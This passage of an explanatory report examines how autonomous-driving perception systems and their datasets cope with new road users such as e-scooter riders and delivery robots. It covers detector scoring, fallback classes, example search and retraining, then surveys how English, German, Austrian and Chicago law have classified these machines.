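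Public datasets give developers little help with these machines. KITTI, *nuScenes* and *Argoverse 2* have no named class for delivery robots, and the "robot dog" class in *LynxScenes* is a poor fit for a six-wheeled one. An annotator using *nuScenes* would have to label a delivery robot as debris or a pushable object, or leave it unlabeled. Driverless vans and robotaxis fit the vehicle classes, but those classes mainly describe a vehicle's body and don't record whether anybody is driving it.

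For driverless vans and robotaxis, an extra attribute would be more useful than a new class. *nuScenes* already marks whether a bicycle has a rider, and annotators could similarly mark whether a vehicle has a driver. Driverless vehicles would stay in the "van" or "car" class, which has many examples, and researchers could still test whether they behave differently from vehicles with drivers. Annotators would often be unable to see through the windscreen, so the attribute would also need an "unknown" value.

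## What can a shipped system do with an object it has no label for?

A shipped system that meets an object outside its label set can still report a broader class, a fallback class such as "other", or only that something is there. Any of these may be enough to keep a car from driving into the object, but the planner still has to predict how it could move next without a specific class. To provide one, the developer has to find examples, relabel old images, retrain the detector and check that it still detects cars and bicycles as well as before.

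### Scores that have to add up to 1

Softmax, the formula that turns a closed-set classifier's raw scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose an e-scooter rider gets raw scores of 3 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and −1 for car. The probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A delivery robot that matches all three classes badly might get −2, −3 and −6. Each score is 5 lower, so the differences are the same and so are the probabilities. The robot's low raw scores were a hint that it resembled none of the classes, but the probabilities don't show it.

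A developer can instead calculate a separate score for each class,

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]

where z is the raw score for that class alone.

| Object | Calculation | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooter rider | Softmax | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| E-scooter rider | Separate scores | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Delivery robot | Softmax | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Delivery robot | Separate scores | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

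Separate scores don't have to add up to 1, so all three can be low for the robot. Two can also be high at once, which suits a rider who stands like a pedestrian but moves on wheels like a cyclist. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) reports that 3D detectors often use separate scores already, while software that recognises rare classes in ordinary images typically uses softmax.

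Low scores alone don't distinguish an unknown object from an empty patch of road, because both can get low scores, and the detector normally outputs no box for either. A network can also give a high score to an object that wasn't in its training data, since training only corrected its scores on the examples in that data.

Training can make the problem worse. Ding, Zhang and Eskandarian explain in *SalienDet* (2023) that ordinary training treats every unlabeled object as background and teaches the network to suppress it. If a training image from 2018 included a scooter that no annotator drew a box around, the detector learned from that image to ignore scooters.

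Detection software can delete even a correct box for a rare object. When two boxes overlap, it usually deletes the one with the lower score, on the assumption that both cover the same object. Peri and colleagues point out that rare classes get lower scores on average, so their boxes tend to be the ones deleted. In one detector they tested, personal mobility shared a group with strollers, debris, emergency vehicles and things that people push or pull. The software could therefore delete a correct "personal mobility" box because it overlapped a higher-scoring "pushable" box. They changed the software to compare only boxes with the same label, which keeps the rare box but can leave the planner with two labels for one object.

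### Backing off to a broader class

A detector that can't separate two narrow classes can report a broader class that contains both. The classes in *nuScenes* form a tree with "object" at the root. Below it are three broad classes for vehicles, pedestrians and movable things, and the narrow classes, such as adult, stroller and personal mobility, are the leaves.

Suppose an e-scooter rider scores 0.40 for adult, 0.35 for personal mobility and 0.85 for pedestrian, and the software reports the narrowest label that scores above 0.5. It will report "pedestrian", which is correct according to the tree. But the planner then gets the same label for people walking and people riding at 20 km/h, as it would from a detector trained on Waymo's labels.

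When a detector backs off to a broader label, the label's usefulness depends on how the developer arranged the class tree. If the developer grouped classes by movement, e-scooter riders and cyclists could share the parent class "person on wheels", and backing off would keep the most useful fact about a rider. A delivery robot has no obvious parent even in that tree, so the detector would have to back off all the way to "object".

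Peri and colleagues trained detectors on all three levels at once. The detectors learned 22 labels instead of 18, so that a stroller counted as a stroller, a pedestrian and an object. This was possible because each label had its own score, whereas with softmax the three correct labels would have competed. They hoped that a network would learn features from thousands of adults that also helped it recognise a few strollers.

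Over the whole set of experiments, average precision for strollers rose from 0.1 to 31.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, but little of that gain came from the tree.

| Change to the laser-scanner detector | Stroller score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One shared set of layers instead of separate groups of classes | 4.3 |
| Training on broad labels as well as narrow ones | 8.7 |
| Checking each detection against a camera | 31.6 |

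The camera check discarded any laser detection that had no camera detection within a set distance. The camera detector was poor by itself, averaging 20.9 across all classes, compared with 39.2 for the laser-scanner detector. But it was good at catching false stroller detections, because a laser scan has too few points to show what a small object is.

The experiment doesn't show how well backing off would work in a car, because Peri and colleagues ignored the broad labels during testing to avoid getting several boxes on one object. The tree also didn't help every detector. With PointPillars, the average for the rarest classes fell from 3.4 to 2.9.

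They also introduced a more lenient score. A "child" box drawn on an adult usually counts as a false alarm, but the new rule ignores it because adults and children have the same parent in the tree. This raised the score for children from 5.3 to 15.2 in the best version. Ignoring confusions with every other class as well raised it only to 16.9, so most of the score lost to confusion between classes came from other kinds of pedestrian.

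Peri and colleagues call this partial credit, but the term slightly overstates it, because a child whom the detector labels only "adult" still counts as a missed child. An e-scooter rider labelled "adult" would likewise count as a missed personal mobility user.

Personal mobility stayed at 0.1 with the shared layers, and the paper gives no figure for the class after the later changes. The 42.3 reached by adding a much stronger camera detector comes from the paper's successor, *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023). Its method averages 57.0 over all 18 classes. The successor also reports 54.6 for FOMO-3D, a 2025 method also built for rare classes, and 47.1 for CCF, a general detector from 2026. CCF averages 79.8 on the common classes but 9.2 on the rare ones, so a newer detector can still do poorly on rare classes.

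### Reporting "other"

A detector learns a fallback class from examples, like any other class, so the class may not cover objects the developer didn't think of. If the examples of "Misc" are trailers and Segways, as in KITTI, the detector learns to recognise trailers and Segways. It may not give the label to a delivery robot, which looks like neither.

Results for mixed classes give some idea of how hard this is. The *nuScenes* class for things people push or pull contains shopping carts, dollies, luggage and rubbish bins. With the shared layers, the detector scored 32.7 on this class but only 4.3 on debris, which is also a mixture. The classes also differ in size and number of examples, so the mixture may not be the main reason for either score.

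A planner can't determine from the label "other" whether a person is on board or whether the object will start moving again. The main advantage of a fallback class is that it makes examples easier to find when a developer later adds a specific class. If annotators put a box around every odd object, a developer who wants a Segway class can search a few thousand "Misc" boxes instead of the whole archive. Finding objects that annotators left in the background still requires the full search.

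Even a team labeling rare objects has to decide which fallback classes to create. *SearchAD* (2026) has fallback classes for animals, animal statues, people on duty, movable objects and construction vehicles. It also labels things that people ride, from skateboards and skis to toy cars, but it has no fallback class for the rest, so an annotator who found a one-wheel would have had no good class for it.

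### Reporting that something is there

Class-agnostic detection can find an object that nobody has labelled. For example, software can divide the area around the car into small cells and mark each one as free or occupied, depending on where the laser scanner's beams hit something above the road. If the occupied cells shift between scans, the object is moving.

If each cell is 20 centimetres wide and the scanner completes ten scans a second, an e-scooter rider at 20 km/h moves 56 centimetres between scans. That is nearly three cells, so the software detects the movement immediately. A delivery robot at 5 km/h moves 14 centimetres, less than one cell, so the software needs two or three scans to confirm that it is moving. A scooter lying flat in the road may be indistinguishable from the surface.

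An unlabelled object is hardest to plan around when it is standing still. A delivery robot that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared up to 5 km/h travels about 1.8 metres in its first two seconds, enough to enter the lane from the kerb, while a rubbish bin stays where it is. If the software detects only that something occupies the space, the car has to either slow down for every bin on collection day or pass them at normal speed when one might be a robot.

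A moving object of unknown class also needs a wide margin. If it can accelerate at up to a in any direction, then after time t it could be as far as ½at² from where its current velocity would take it. If a is 3 metres per second squared, the margin after two seconds is 6 metres in every direction, which covers most of a narrow street. If the planner knew the object could manage only 1 metre per second squared, the margin would be 2 metres. A class label is valuable largely because it lets the planner rule out movements the object can't make.

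Camera-based detectors can also find objects without naming them. Ding and colleagues add a saliency map to each image, which highlights whatever stands out from the background. Computing the map requires no training on particular classes. They then train the detector to treat everything it finds as a single class. They report better results on unknown objects than existing methods on KITTI, nuScenes and a third driving dataset.

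This result is weaker evidence about new kinds of road users than it sounds. The main detector wasn't trained on labels for the "unknown" objects, but to decide where to highlight the test images, the researchers first trained a small network on sample images in which both the known and the "unknown" objects were labelled. They also could only score the method on objects that annotators had labelled, because they couldn't tell from the labels whether a box around anything else was a discovery or a mistake.

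### Finding enough examples

All three responses are stopgaps until the next version of the detector. To train that version to recognise e-scooter riders, a developer needs pictures of them. Detectors trained on *MicroVision*, which had about 5,000 labelled riders, did well. A company probably has that many in its archive but would have to find them.

*SearchAD* shows how much work it takes to label rare objects. Annotators spent an average of more than a minute on each of its more than 400,000 images, and others reviewed each image at least twice. The 30 rarest of its 90 classes each appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images released with labels.

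The team also had eight models rank about 79,000 test images, once by how well they matched a written description and once by how well they matched five example pictures. A ranking with all the relevant images at the top scores 100%. The table gives results for five of the models on two classes. "Cityscooter" probably comes from the German "Cityroller", a stand-up scooter.

| Model | Cityscooter, from text | Segway, from text | Cityscooter, from pictures | Segway, from pictures |
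|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARADIO | 4.44% | 14.95% | 0.37% | 0.05% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 2.49% | 13.92% | 0.63% | 0.48% |
| SigLIP2 | 1.06% | 0.03% | 0.29% | 8.75% |
| NACLIP | 0.94% | 0.38% | 1.29% | 0.02% |
| GroundingDINO | 0.29% | 10.47% | 0.46% | 3.32% |

The Segway scores vary so much that they may depend on a handful of images. In a smaller validation set, three models scored 100% on firefighters by ranking one picture first. The scooter scores are low for every model, possibly because "scooter" also describes small motorcycles, which are far more common in traffic.

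The best model averaged only 14.27% over all 90 classes, and the team calls the results unsatisfactory. Models often returned something related to the search term instead of the thing itself. A search for cows returned traffic signs with cows on them, and a search for medical staff returned ambulances. Some models mistook a dirty windscreen for fog. Extra training on the new labels raised one model, BLIP2, only from 9.14% to 12.06%.

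A poor search can still save a lot of time. Suppose a developer wants 5,000 images with scooters, one image in a thousand contains one, and a person needs five seconds to check each image. Going through the archive in order would take about 6,900 hours. If 4.44% of the images the software suggests contain scooters, checking them takes about 160 hours. The second estimate is optimistic, because the 4.44% score is an average and the suggestions get worse further down the list.

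The bigger problem is that the search is much worse at finding small objects. *SearchAD* tested BLIP2 separately by object size, and the model scored 13.51% on the largest third and 1.45% on the smallest third. A developer who relies on such a search will collect mostly large, close riders. Detectors trained on *MicroVision* already handled those well but had trouble with distant riders, so the developer would be short of distant examples, which matter most.

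Search speed also matters when an archive has millions of images. BLIP2 can process the images once in advance, and searching the test set then took under six seconds, or 0.28 seconds with an index. GroundingDINO has to process the images again for each new query and took more than 20 hours.

### Relabelling the old images

Once the developer has examples, annotators need a guideline for labeling them. *SearchAD* gave its annotators difficult cases along with the definitions. For example, a ball on a poster does not count as a ball, and the box around an occupied wheelchair includes the person. The team also checked the work every week and used the annotators' questions as training material, which is a sensible way to find unclear definitions.

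The guideline then has to apply to the old images as well as the new ones. If annotators followed Waymo's rule in the old images, they labeled scooter riders as pedestrians. If they label them as e-scooter riders in the new images, the detector will be trained on conflicting labels for the same kind of object. The developer can fix this by relabeling the old pedestrians. It takes less work to leave the old pedestrians out when calculating the detector's errors on the new class, which also avoids the conflict.

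Software can do part of the relabelling. Ding and colleagues run their detector over the original training images and compare the boxes it proposes with the existing labels to mark unknown objects. They can then train any ordinary detector on the relabelled images. A person still has to check which of the "unknown" boxes contain scooters.

Relabelling also shows how much a label set had left out. KITTI has eight classes, but the *SearchAD* annotators found 47 of their 90 rare classes in its images. The only source that contained all 90, including scooters and Segways, was a collection from the mapping company Mapillary. Its own labels cover only traffic signs, so the people who labelled the images had no reason to mark the scooters. Some road users that look new in the data had therefore been recorded earlier but not labelled.

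KITTI and other early driving recordings predate rental e-scooters. An old archive can supply images of people on kick scooters and Segways, which may help a detector learn what a standing rider looks like, but the developer still needs recent recordings from cities with rental scooters.

### Checking the old classes

After retraining, the developer has to test the whole label set, because a new class can make a detector worse at the old ones. Peri and colleagues trained two designs of laser-scanner detector on the ten classes of the *nuScenes* benchmark and then on 18. One design divides the classes into groups with separate layers, and the other shares its layers among all the classes. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

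| Class | Separate groups, 10 classes | Separate groups, 18 classes | Shared layers, 10 classes | Shared layers, 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 87.7 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Truck | 63.6 | 49.4 | 64.8 | 62.7 |
| Bus | 72.7 | 55.7 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| Motorcycle | 64.7 | 48.9 | 65.9 | 62.8 |
| Bicycle | 47.9 | 33.6 | 53.6 | 48.5 |

With separate groups, the larger label set lowered the score for bicycles by 14 points and for buses by 17. The score for cars also fell, although cars had a group to themselves in both versions. Sharing the layers avoided most of the loss, but the bicycle score still fell by 5 points. A company that added an e-scooter class this way could make its cars safer for people on scooters but more dangerous for cyclists, who outnumber scooter riders in many cities.

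The experiment added several classes at once, so a single new class might do less harm, but a developer can't assume so without testing. In the shared design, each new class adds only one layer to the network, which could easily give the impression that the rest of the detector will behave as before.

If e-scooter riders used to count as pedestrians and now have their own class, the old and new pedestrian scores describe different groups of people. To compare the versions fairly, the developer can merge the two classes after detection and check whether the new version finds at least as many of these people as the old one did. The developer can then check separately how often the new version correctly distinguishes riders from walkers.

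Finally, the prediction software has to accept the new label before the update goes out to cars. It may have rules or training data for pedestrians and cyclists but none for "e-scooter rider". If it handles unfamiliar labels by predicting that the object will stay still, the new detector could make the car behave worse around riders whom the old version labelled as cyclists. The developer therefore has to test the detector, prediction software and planner together, and keep monitoring them after release, as some safety standards require. Ma and colleagues similarly note that their own scores measure detection and can't show how safely a car will drive.

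## How has the law classified e-scooters, one-wheels and delivery robots?

The law often puts an e-scooter in different classes for different purposes. In Germany, an e-scooter is a motor vehicle, but its rider follows mostly the same traffic rules as a cyclist. In England, a rental e-scooter needs motor insurance and may use cycle lanes, while a privately owned scooter of the same design may not use public roads. A detector that gives each object a single label can't represent these multiple classes, and camera images can't show who owns a scooter.

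Courts often had to classify new machines before legislators did, because a judge has to reach a verdict even if no rule covers the machine. The courts asked whether each machine fitted words that Parliament had chosen years or decades earlier. Legislators later wrote new categories with precise measurements, and some of these categories include e-scooters but exclude one-wheels.

### Is a bicycle a carriage?

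In *Taylor v Goodwin*, in March 1879, two English judges had to decide whether the *Highway Act 1835* covered bicycles. Magistrates had convicted a man of riding a bicycle at a furious pace under section 78, which applies to "the driver of any carriage whatsoever". The defence argued that bicycles were unknown when Parliament passed the Act, that nobody speaks of "driving" one, and that if wheels alone made something a carriage, wheeled skates would be carriages too.

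Mr Justice Mellor accepted that bicycles may have been unknown in 1835, but thought the word "carriage" was broad enough to cover a machine that carries its rider. He reasoned that a cyclist both guides and propels the bicycle, and so drives it much as an engine driver drives an engine. He also relied on the law's purpose of stopping people from endangering others with any sort of carriage. The conviction stood, and The Spectator called the decision fortunate because Parliament would otherwise have had to pass a new Act for bicycles and tricycles.

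Despite the ruling, a magistrate in 1885 dismissed a furious-driving case against a cyclist because he thought he had no jurisdiction, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The Home Secretary told MPs that he could not understand the magistrate's decision. Parliament settled the question in 1888 by declaring bicycles, tricycles, velocipedes "and other similar machines" to be carriages under the Highway Acts, according to Police Professional's *Criminal Law Week* (2011).

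Even so, a bicycle was not a carriage for every purpose. In *Williams v Ellis* (1880), the court decided that a bicycle was not a carriage for a turnpike toll, because the local Act defined the word more narrowly. In *Cannan v Earl of Abingdon* (1900), Mr Justice Bigham decided that it was one at a toll bridge over the Thames, because a bicycle carries a person and can carry goods. The decisions are consistent because the courts were interpreting different Acts, whereas an annotator with a single guideline has to choose one class for all purposes.

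### When does a scooter become a motor vehicle?

The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines a motor vehicle as "a mechanically propelled vehicle intended or adapted for use on roads". The High Court applied this definition to a stand-up scooter in *DPP v Saddington* (2000). Mr Saddington had ridden a Go-Ped, which has a small petrol engine and a top speed of 20 mph (32 km/h), through a red light while disqualified from driving. If it was a motor vehicle, he also needed insurance. The magistrates decided it wasn't, and the prosecution appealed.

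The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v King* (2008), which concerned an electric scooter, reprints much of the earlier reasoning. The test is whether a reasonable person looking at the machine would say that one of its uses would be on the roads. That person must expect some general use there, so a single foolish trip isn't enough. But they don't have to think that riding it on the road is a good idea.

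The Go-Ped had poor brakes and steering and no lights. The defendant stressed the scooter's dangers to argue that riding it on the road was lawful, and Lord Justice Pill remarked on the irony. The judge still decided that it was a motor vehicle, because riders would be tempted to use it to get through traffic and many would ignore the distributors' advice to keep off the roads.

Under this test, a machine's legal class depends partly on how many people ride it. In *Saddington*, the lawyers on both sides agreed that many similar scooters were in circulation. The prosecution failed in a 1963 case about a go-kart because the judges had no evidence that anyone else used go-karts on roads, and the defendant had used his on only one day. A new machine might therefore become a motor vehicle a few years after it goes on sale, without any change to the machine or the statute.

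The 2008 judgment shows how hard it is to classify a new kind of machine. Paul King, who was disqualified from driving, had bought a City Mantis electric scooter for £60 and ridden it on a road in Yeovil. It had a seat, a top speed of about 10 mph and an on/off button instead of an accelerator. A district judge acquitted him after asking when an electric scooter stops being a toy. The judge also relied on his own experience to conclude that other people didn't ride such scooters on the road.

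The High Court decided that he had misdirected himself, because a scooter can be a toy and still be likely to be ridden on roads. It also questioned his reliance on personal experience. The prosecution said the scooter was one of the first of its kind sold in that part of Somerset. If so, the lack of other riders was weak evidence of how people would use it.

### The Segway on a Barnsley pavement

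In February 2010, Phillip Coates rode a Segway along a pavement in Barnsley. A district judge convicted him under section 72 of the Highway Act 1835, which makes it an offence to "wilfully ride" on a footpath beside a road, or to lead or drive a carriage on one. The judge fined him £75, and the High Court upheld the conviction in July 2011.

The judges reached this result in several ways, according to Police Professional:

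| Question | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Was he riding? | Yes. Someone whom a wheeled machine carries along can be riding it, whether they stand or sit |
| Was he driving a carriage? | Yes. A cyclist drives a carriage, and a Segway is similar enough to a bicycle |
| Did the 1888 Act apply? | Yes. A Segway is one of the "other similar machines" |
| Was it a motor vehicle? | Yes. A reasonable person would expect people to use it on roads, and the 1988 Act counts every motor vehicle as a carriage |

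The first answer was enough to convict him, so the prosecution didn't need to call the Segway a motor vehicle, as ObiterJ (2011) points out in *What is a Segway?*. The judges considered the question because the lower court had dealt with it. According to the summary of *Coates v Crown Prosecution Service*, the manufacturer's statement that Segways were not intended for use on roads could not decide the matter because the test is objective. It also didn't matter that some other European countries allowed Segways on pavements.

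Counting the Segway as a motor vehicle also made it hard to ride legally on the road. According to The Independent, campaigners complained that riders could not use the pavement because a Segway was a motor vehicle, and could not use the road because it didn't meet the requirements for one. The court could only decide whether Coates had broken the law. Unlike a legislature, it could not write equipment standards for Segways.

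In its 2018 information sheet *Powered transporters*, the British government applies the same reasoning to newer machines and treats e-scooters, hoverboards and powered unicycles as motor vehicles. Riders may not use them on pavements or in cycle lanes. They could in principle use the road if they met the rules on insurance, registration, tax and construction, but the government expects most to find this very difficult.

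Mobility scooters and wheelchairs are exempt from the pavement ban. In January 2026, the government asked whether disabled people should be able to use other devices, including powered transporters, on roads or pavements, according to the Department for Transport's *Government seeks views to modernise laws on powered mobility devices* (2026). If it allows this, the rules for an e-scooter could depend on whether its rider is disabled, which a detector often couldn't determine.

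### A temporary class in England

England began trials of rental e-scooters in July 2020. The Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) explains that an e-scooter remains a motor vehicle during the trials, but the department created a subcategory with lighter rules. The operator must provide motor insurance, and the rider needs at least a provisional driving licence. The scooter doesn't need registration, vehicle tax or type approval, the official check of a vehicle's design before sale. Riders don't have to wear a motorcycle helmet.

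The department treats trial e-scooters much like bicycles in deciding where they can be ridden. It changed the definition of a cycle lane to include e-scooters, so riders may use these lanes where the council has updated its traffic orders. It could not do the same for cycle tracks, because an Act of Parliament defines them. A council that wants to allow e-scooters on a cycle track must first redesignate it as a cycle lane. The lanes open to riders can therefore differ between trial cities.

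The trials were supposed to end in November 2021. The government has extended them five times, most recently to May 2028, partly to gather more evidence on safety. Privately owned e-scooters remain illegal on public roads. LBC's *E-scooter laws ‘clearly not understood by everyone’* reports a survey of 13,631 drivers in which 44% did not know that private scooters are legal only on private land.

The government has promised a permanent law as soon as parliamentary time allows, but had not passed one by November 2026. It also plans to consult on helmets, registration and insurance. An Act passed in April 2026 lets ministers introduce licences for shared micromobility schemes, but the consultation that opened in November covers only shared cycles, according to News Anyway's *DfT proposes licensing for shared e-bike schemes in England* (2026). Rental e-scooters would probably come under the same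 licensing system later.

### Germany's small electric vehicles

Germany created a permanent category in June 2019, the *Elektrokleinstfahrzeug* or "small electric vehicle". These are motor vehicles with a top speed of 6 to 20 km/h, according to Polizei NRW's *Kompakte Informationen zum Elektrokleinstfahrzeug (EKF)* (2024). They must either have no seat or be self-balancing, and must have a handlebar or a bar to hold on to.

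The new regulation also replaced a 2009 ordinance on mobility aids and extended to Segways, as the road safety campaign Gib Acht im Verkehr (2019) explains. Segways therefore changed legal category without any change in shape. The text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the German justice ministry, limits machines to 2 metres in length, 70 centimetres in width and 55 kilograms in weight without the rider.

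The table compares the German category with the one for England's trials.

| Feature | Germany | England's trials |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 6 to 20 km/h | Up to 15.5 mph (25 km/h) |
| Motor power | 500 watts, or 1,400 if at least 60% goes to balancing | 500 watts |
| Weight without rider | Up to 55 kg | Up to 55 kg |
| Steering | Handlebar or holding bar, at least 70 cm long if there is no seat | Handlebars mechanically linked to the steered wheel |
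| Wheels | Number not part of the definition | Two, one behind the other |
| Segway | Included | Excluded, because its wheels are side by side |
| One-wheel | Excluded, because it has no bar | Excluded, because it has one wheel and no handlebars |

One-wheels fall outside the German definition because they have no bar, although they balance themselves and a slow model could meet the limits on speed, power and weight. *Klassifizierung von unechten Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (Schäler, 2025), a guide for police officers, explains the consequences. An electric unicycle needs registration because no exemption applies to it, but its owner can't register it. It can't get European type approval because it has no seat and balances itself, and it can't get German approval because it has no bar. The rider also needs a driving licence, but the motorcycle categories don't cover vehicles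 with only one wheel.

British Segway campaigners complained about the same trap, but here a rule written for new machines helped to create it. The Bundestag's lobbying register lists a proposal, *Erweiterung der eKFV um Fahrzeuge ohne Lenk- und Haltestange*, to extend the regulation to vehicles without a bar. A driver would be wrong to conclude from the law that there are no one-wheels on German roads, since Schäler would have had little reason to write a guide to them if police never encountered them.

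### Whose rules does a scooter rider follow?

In a draft printed by the Bundesrat (2019), the upper house of parliament, the German government argued for treating scooter riders like cyclists in traffic because machines with a top speed of 12 to 20 km/h are most like bicycles in how they ride and how other road users perceive them. The draft would also have let machines slower than 12 km/h use areas meant for pedestrians. It classified machines by how they move, and prediction software needs the same kind of classification.

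According to the Bundestag, a new regulation moves the rules for e-scooters into the general road traffic code and brings them closer to the rules for bicycles where possible. Witt reports in *Neue Regeln für die E-Scooter-Nutzung* that riders will be able to use the green arrow that lets cyclists turn at a red light. The changes to the traffic code take effect in March 2027.

New scooters must also have indicators from January 2027, while older ones can stay in use without them. Indicators would help a car predict a rider's turn, but scooters without them will remain on German streets for years, so the lack of a signal won't reliably mean that a rider is going straight on.

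On liability, the law is moving in the other direction and starting to treat e-scooters more like cars. Until now, vehicles with a top speed of 20 km/h have been exempt from the rule that makes a vehicle's keeper pay for crash damage even when the keeper is not at fault. *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat approved a change on 25 September 2026 that ends this exemption for e-scooters. Witt's practical reason for the change is that riders sometimes flee after a crash, leaving the injured person with nobody to claim from. Under keeper liability, that person can claim against the rental company.

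These changes are compatible because a scooter's speed and manoeuvrability matter more when deciding who should use a cycle path than when deciding who should pay an injured pedestrian. A label set for driving must mainly serve the first kind of purpose, so there is little reason for it to use the insurers' term.

From 1 May 2026, Austria classes e-scooters as vehicles, with rules on brakes, reflectors and indicators, but allows them only where cycling is allowed, according to auto motor und sport's *Neue StVO-Regeln in Österreich ab 1.5*. E-mopeds became motor vehicles on 1 October 2026, so they need registration and insurance and may no longer use cycle paths. Visitors must follow the Austrian rules too, so they break the law if they ride one of the many German-approved scooters that have no indicators at the ends of the handlebar.

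Austria's rule change for e-mopeds may matter more for perception than its change for e-scooters. Couriers often use e-mopeds, which had to move from the cycle path to the road in October. A car whose perception system was trained on e-mopeds in cycle paths would then encounter them in its own lane, although their appearance had not changed.

### Delivery robots in Chicago

Chicago has put delivery robots into a temporary category. The city council approved a pilot for "personal delivery devices" in September 2022, according to WTTW's *The Robots Are Coming* (2022). The pilot operates under an Emerging Business Permit, which the city uses for businesses that don't fit any of its existing licences, much like a fallback class in a dataset. The pilot will not continue past May 2027 unless the council acts, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists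 say*.

Chicago's delivery robots travel on sidewalks and in crosswalks and deliver food within a small radius of restaurants and grocery stores, according to the city's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. The first company, Coco, received its licence in November 2024, and Serve launched in September 2025, CBS News reports. About 100 robots now operate in the city. Officials want to find out whether robots can safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing people on the sidewalk.

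An Emerging Business Permit classifies the company, which alone doesn't determine how its robots should behave at a crossing or whether a turning driver has to give way to them. Driving systems have to account for both. In Tallinn, whether the driver has to give way depends on whether the robot has already started to cross. A developer who moves a driving system to a new city has to find out which rule applies there, because the robot's appearance doesn't indicate it.

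Robots in the pilot have hit the glass of bus shelters, and the city's two responsible departments contacted both companies to find out why, according to Government Technology. A pilot lets the city collect such evidence before it writes a permanent rule.

The old wording of English law may fit a delivery robot less well than it fits a Segway. A robot that carries groceries could be a carriage under Mr Justice Bigham's reasoning about the toll bridge. But section 72 of the 1835 Act makes it an offence to ride on a footpath, or to lead or drive a carriage there, and nobody rides a delivery robot. A remote supervisor who steers one might count as driving it, since Mr Justice Mellor thought that a driver is a person who guides and propels a machine, but a robot that steers itself has no obvious driver.

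Starship's robots have delivered groceries in Milton Keynes since 2018, but no English court seems to have decided whether section 72 applies to them. The courts classified the bicycle and the Segway by comparing each to something a person already rode or drove. That approach works less well for a machine with nobody on it, even if a judge easily decides that it is a vehicle.

### Classes in crash statistics

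Crash records use their own categories, which may not match those in traffic law. British and German statistics count e-scooters separately. LBC, citing the Department for Transport, reports 1,377 collisions involving e-scooters in 2025, in which 10 people, all e-scooter riders, died and 484 were seriously injured. Witt reports that German police recorded nearly 12,000 e-scooter accidents in one year, about 27% more than the year before.

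These totals can't show which country is safer for riders. Private scooters are legal on German roads and illegal on British ones, so the number of trips probably differs a lot, and police may not record the same kinds of accident. But a separate category lets each government track changes from year to year.

In NHTSA's general crash databases, the category that fits an e-scooter rider is a type of non-motorist, as are the categories for pedestrians and cyclists. Under British law, an e-scooter is a motor vehicle. A researcher who combined data from the two countries by matching the words "motor vehicle" would miss the American riders.

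### How long the rules took

The delay between a machine's arrival and a rule for it has ranged from less than two years to more than a decade. In the table, the delay starts in the month when the Segway was unveiled or when Bird started its first rental fleet, except in the last two rows.

| Machine | Arrival | Legal response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | December 2001 | German mobility aids ordinance, July 2009 | 7 years 7 months |
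| Segway | December 2001 | High Court judgment on Coates, July 2011 | 9 years 7 months |
| E-scooter | September 2017 | German regulation, June 2019 | 1 year 9 months |
| E-scooter | September 2017 | Rental trials in England, July 2020 | 2 years 10 months |
| E-scooter | September 2017 | Austrian equipment rules, May 2026 | 8 years 8 months |
| Private e-scooter in England | September 2017 | No permanent law by November 2026 | More than 9 years so far |
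| Electric unicycle in Germany | 2011 | No route to approval by November 2025 | About 14 years so far |
| Delivery robot in Chicago | November 2024 | Pilot approved, September 2022 | Rule came 2 years 2 months earlier |

These figures are rough, because a machine doesn't arrive everywhere at once. Bird's first fleet was in California, and rental companies could not legally offer e-scooters on German roads until the regulation allowed them. Chicago's council also acted before the robots arrived. When a company needs permission to operate, the rule tends to come first, but private buyers of one-wheels can start riding without waiting for a rule. The date of a court ruling also depends on when the police stop a rider.

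Germany regulated e-scooters nearly seven years before *MicroVision* appeared, so a developer watching for new vehicle regulations would have had early warning of them. The same method would have missed one-wheels, because Germany never created a category for them.

The last table shows how the category depends on the machine, the place and the purpose of the rule.

| Machine | Place and year | Category | Purpose |
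|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | England, 1879 | Carriage | Punishing furious riding |
| Bicycle | English turnpike, 1880 | Not a carriage | Tolls |
| Go-Ped | England, 2000 | Motor vehicle | Driving licence and insurance |
| Segway | England, 2011 | Carriage and motor vehicle | Keeping pavements clear |
| Segway | Germany, 2019 | Small electric vehicle | Permission to use roads |
| Electric unicycle | UK, 2018 | Motor vehicle | Road and pavement rules |
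| Electric unicycle | Germany, 2025 | Motor vehicle that can't be registered | Registration |
| E-scooter | Germany, 2019 | Similar to a bicycle | Conduct in traffic |
| E-scooter | Germany, approved 2026 | Same as other motor vehicles | Keeper's liability |
| Rental e-scooter | England, 2020 | Motor vehicle | Insurance and driving licence |
| Rental e-scooter | England, 2020 | Similar to a bicycle | Use of cycle lanes |
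| E-scooter | Austria, 2026 | Vehicle | Equipment and conduct |
| E-scooter rider | US crash databases | Non-motorist | Statistics |
| Delivery robot | Chicago, 2022 | Personal delivery device | Licensing the operator |

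## Is an e-scooter rider an old kind of road user or a new one?

Whether an e-scooter rider is an old kind of road user or a new one probably depends on what the classification is for. A collision can injure an e-scooter rider about as badly as a pedestrian, but the rider moves more like a cyclist, and no further fact about scooters determines which similarity should count. Philosophers who have written about new cases suggest two other answers. The old categories may already have included or excluded scooter riders before anybody asked, or the question may have been open until somebody decided it. Which answer is right affects whether a detector that labelled a rider "pedestrian" in 2018 made a mistake.

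### A cat that comes back to life

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), William Kneale suggested the English term for Waismann's German phrase, which means "the porosity of concepts".

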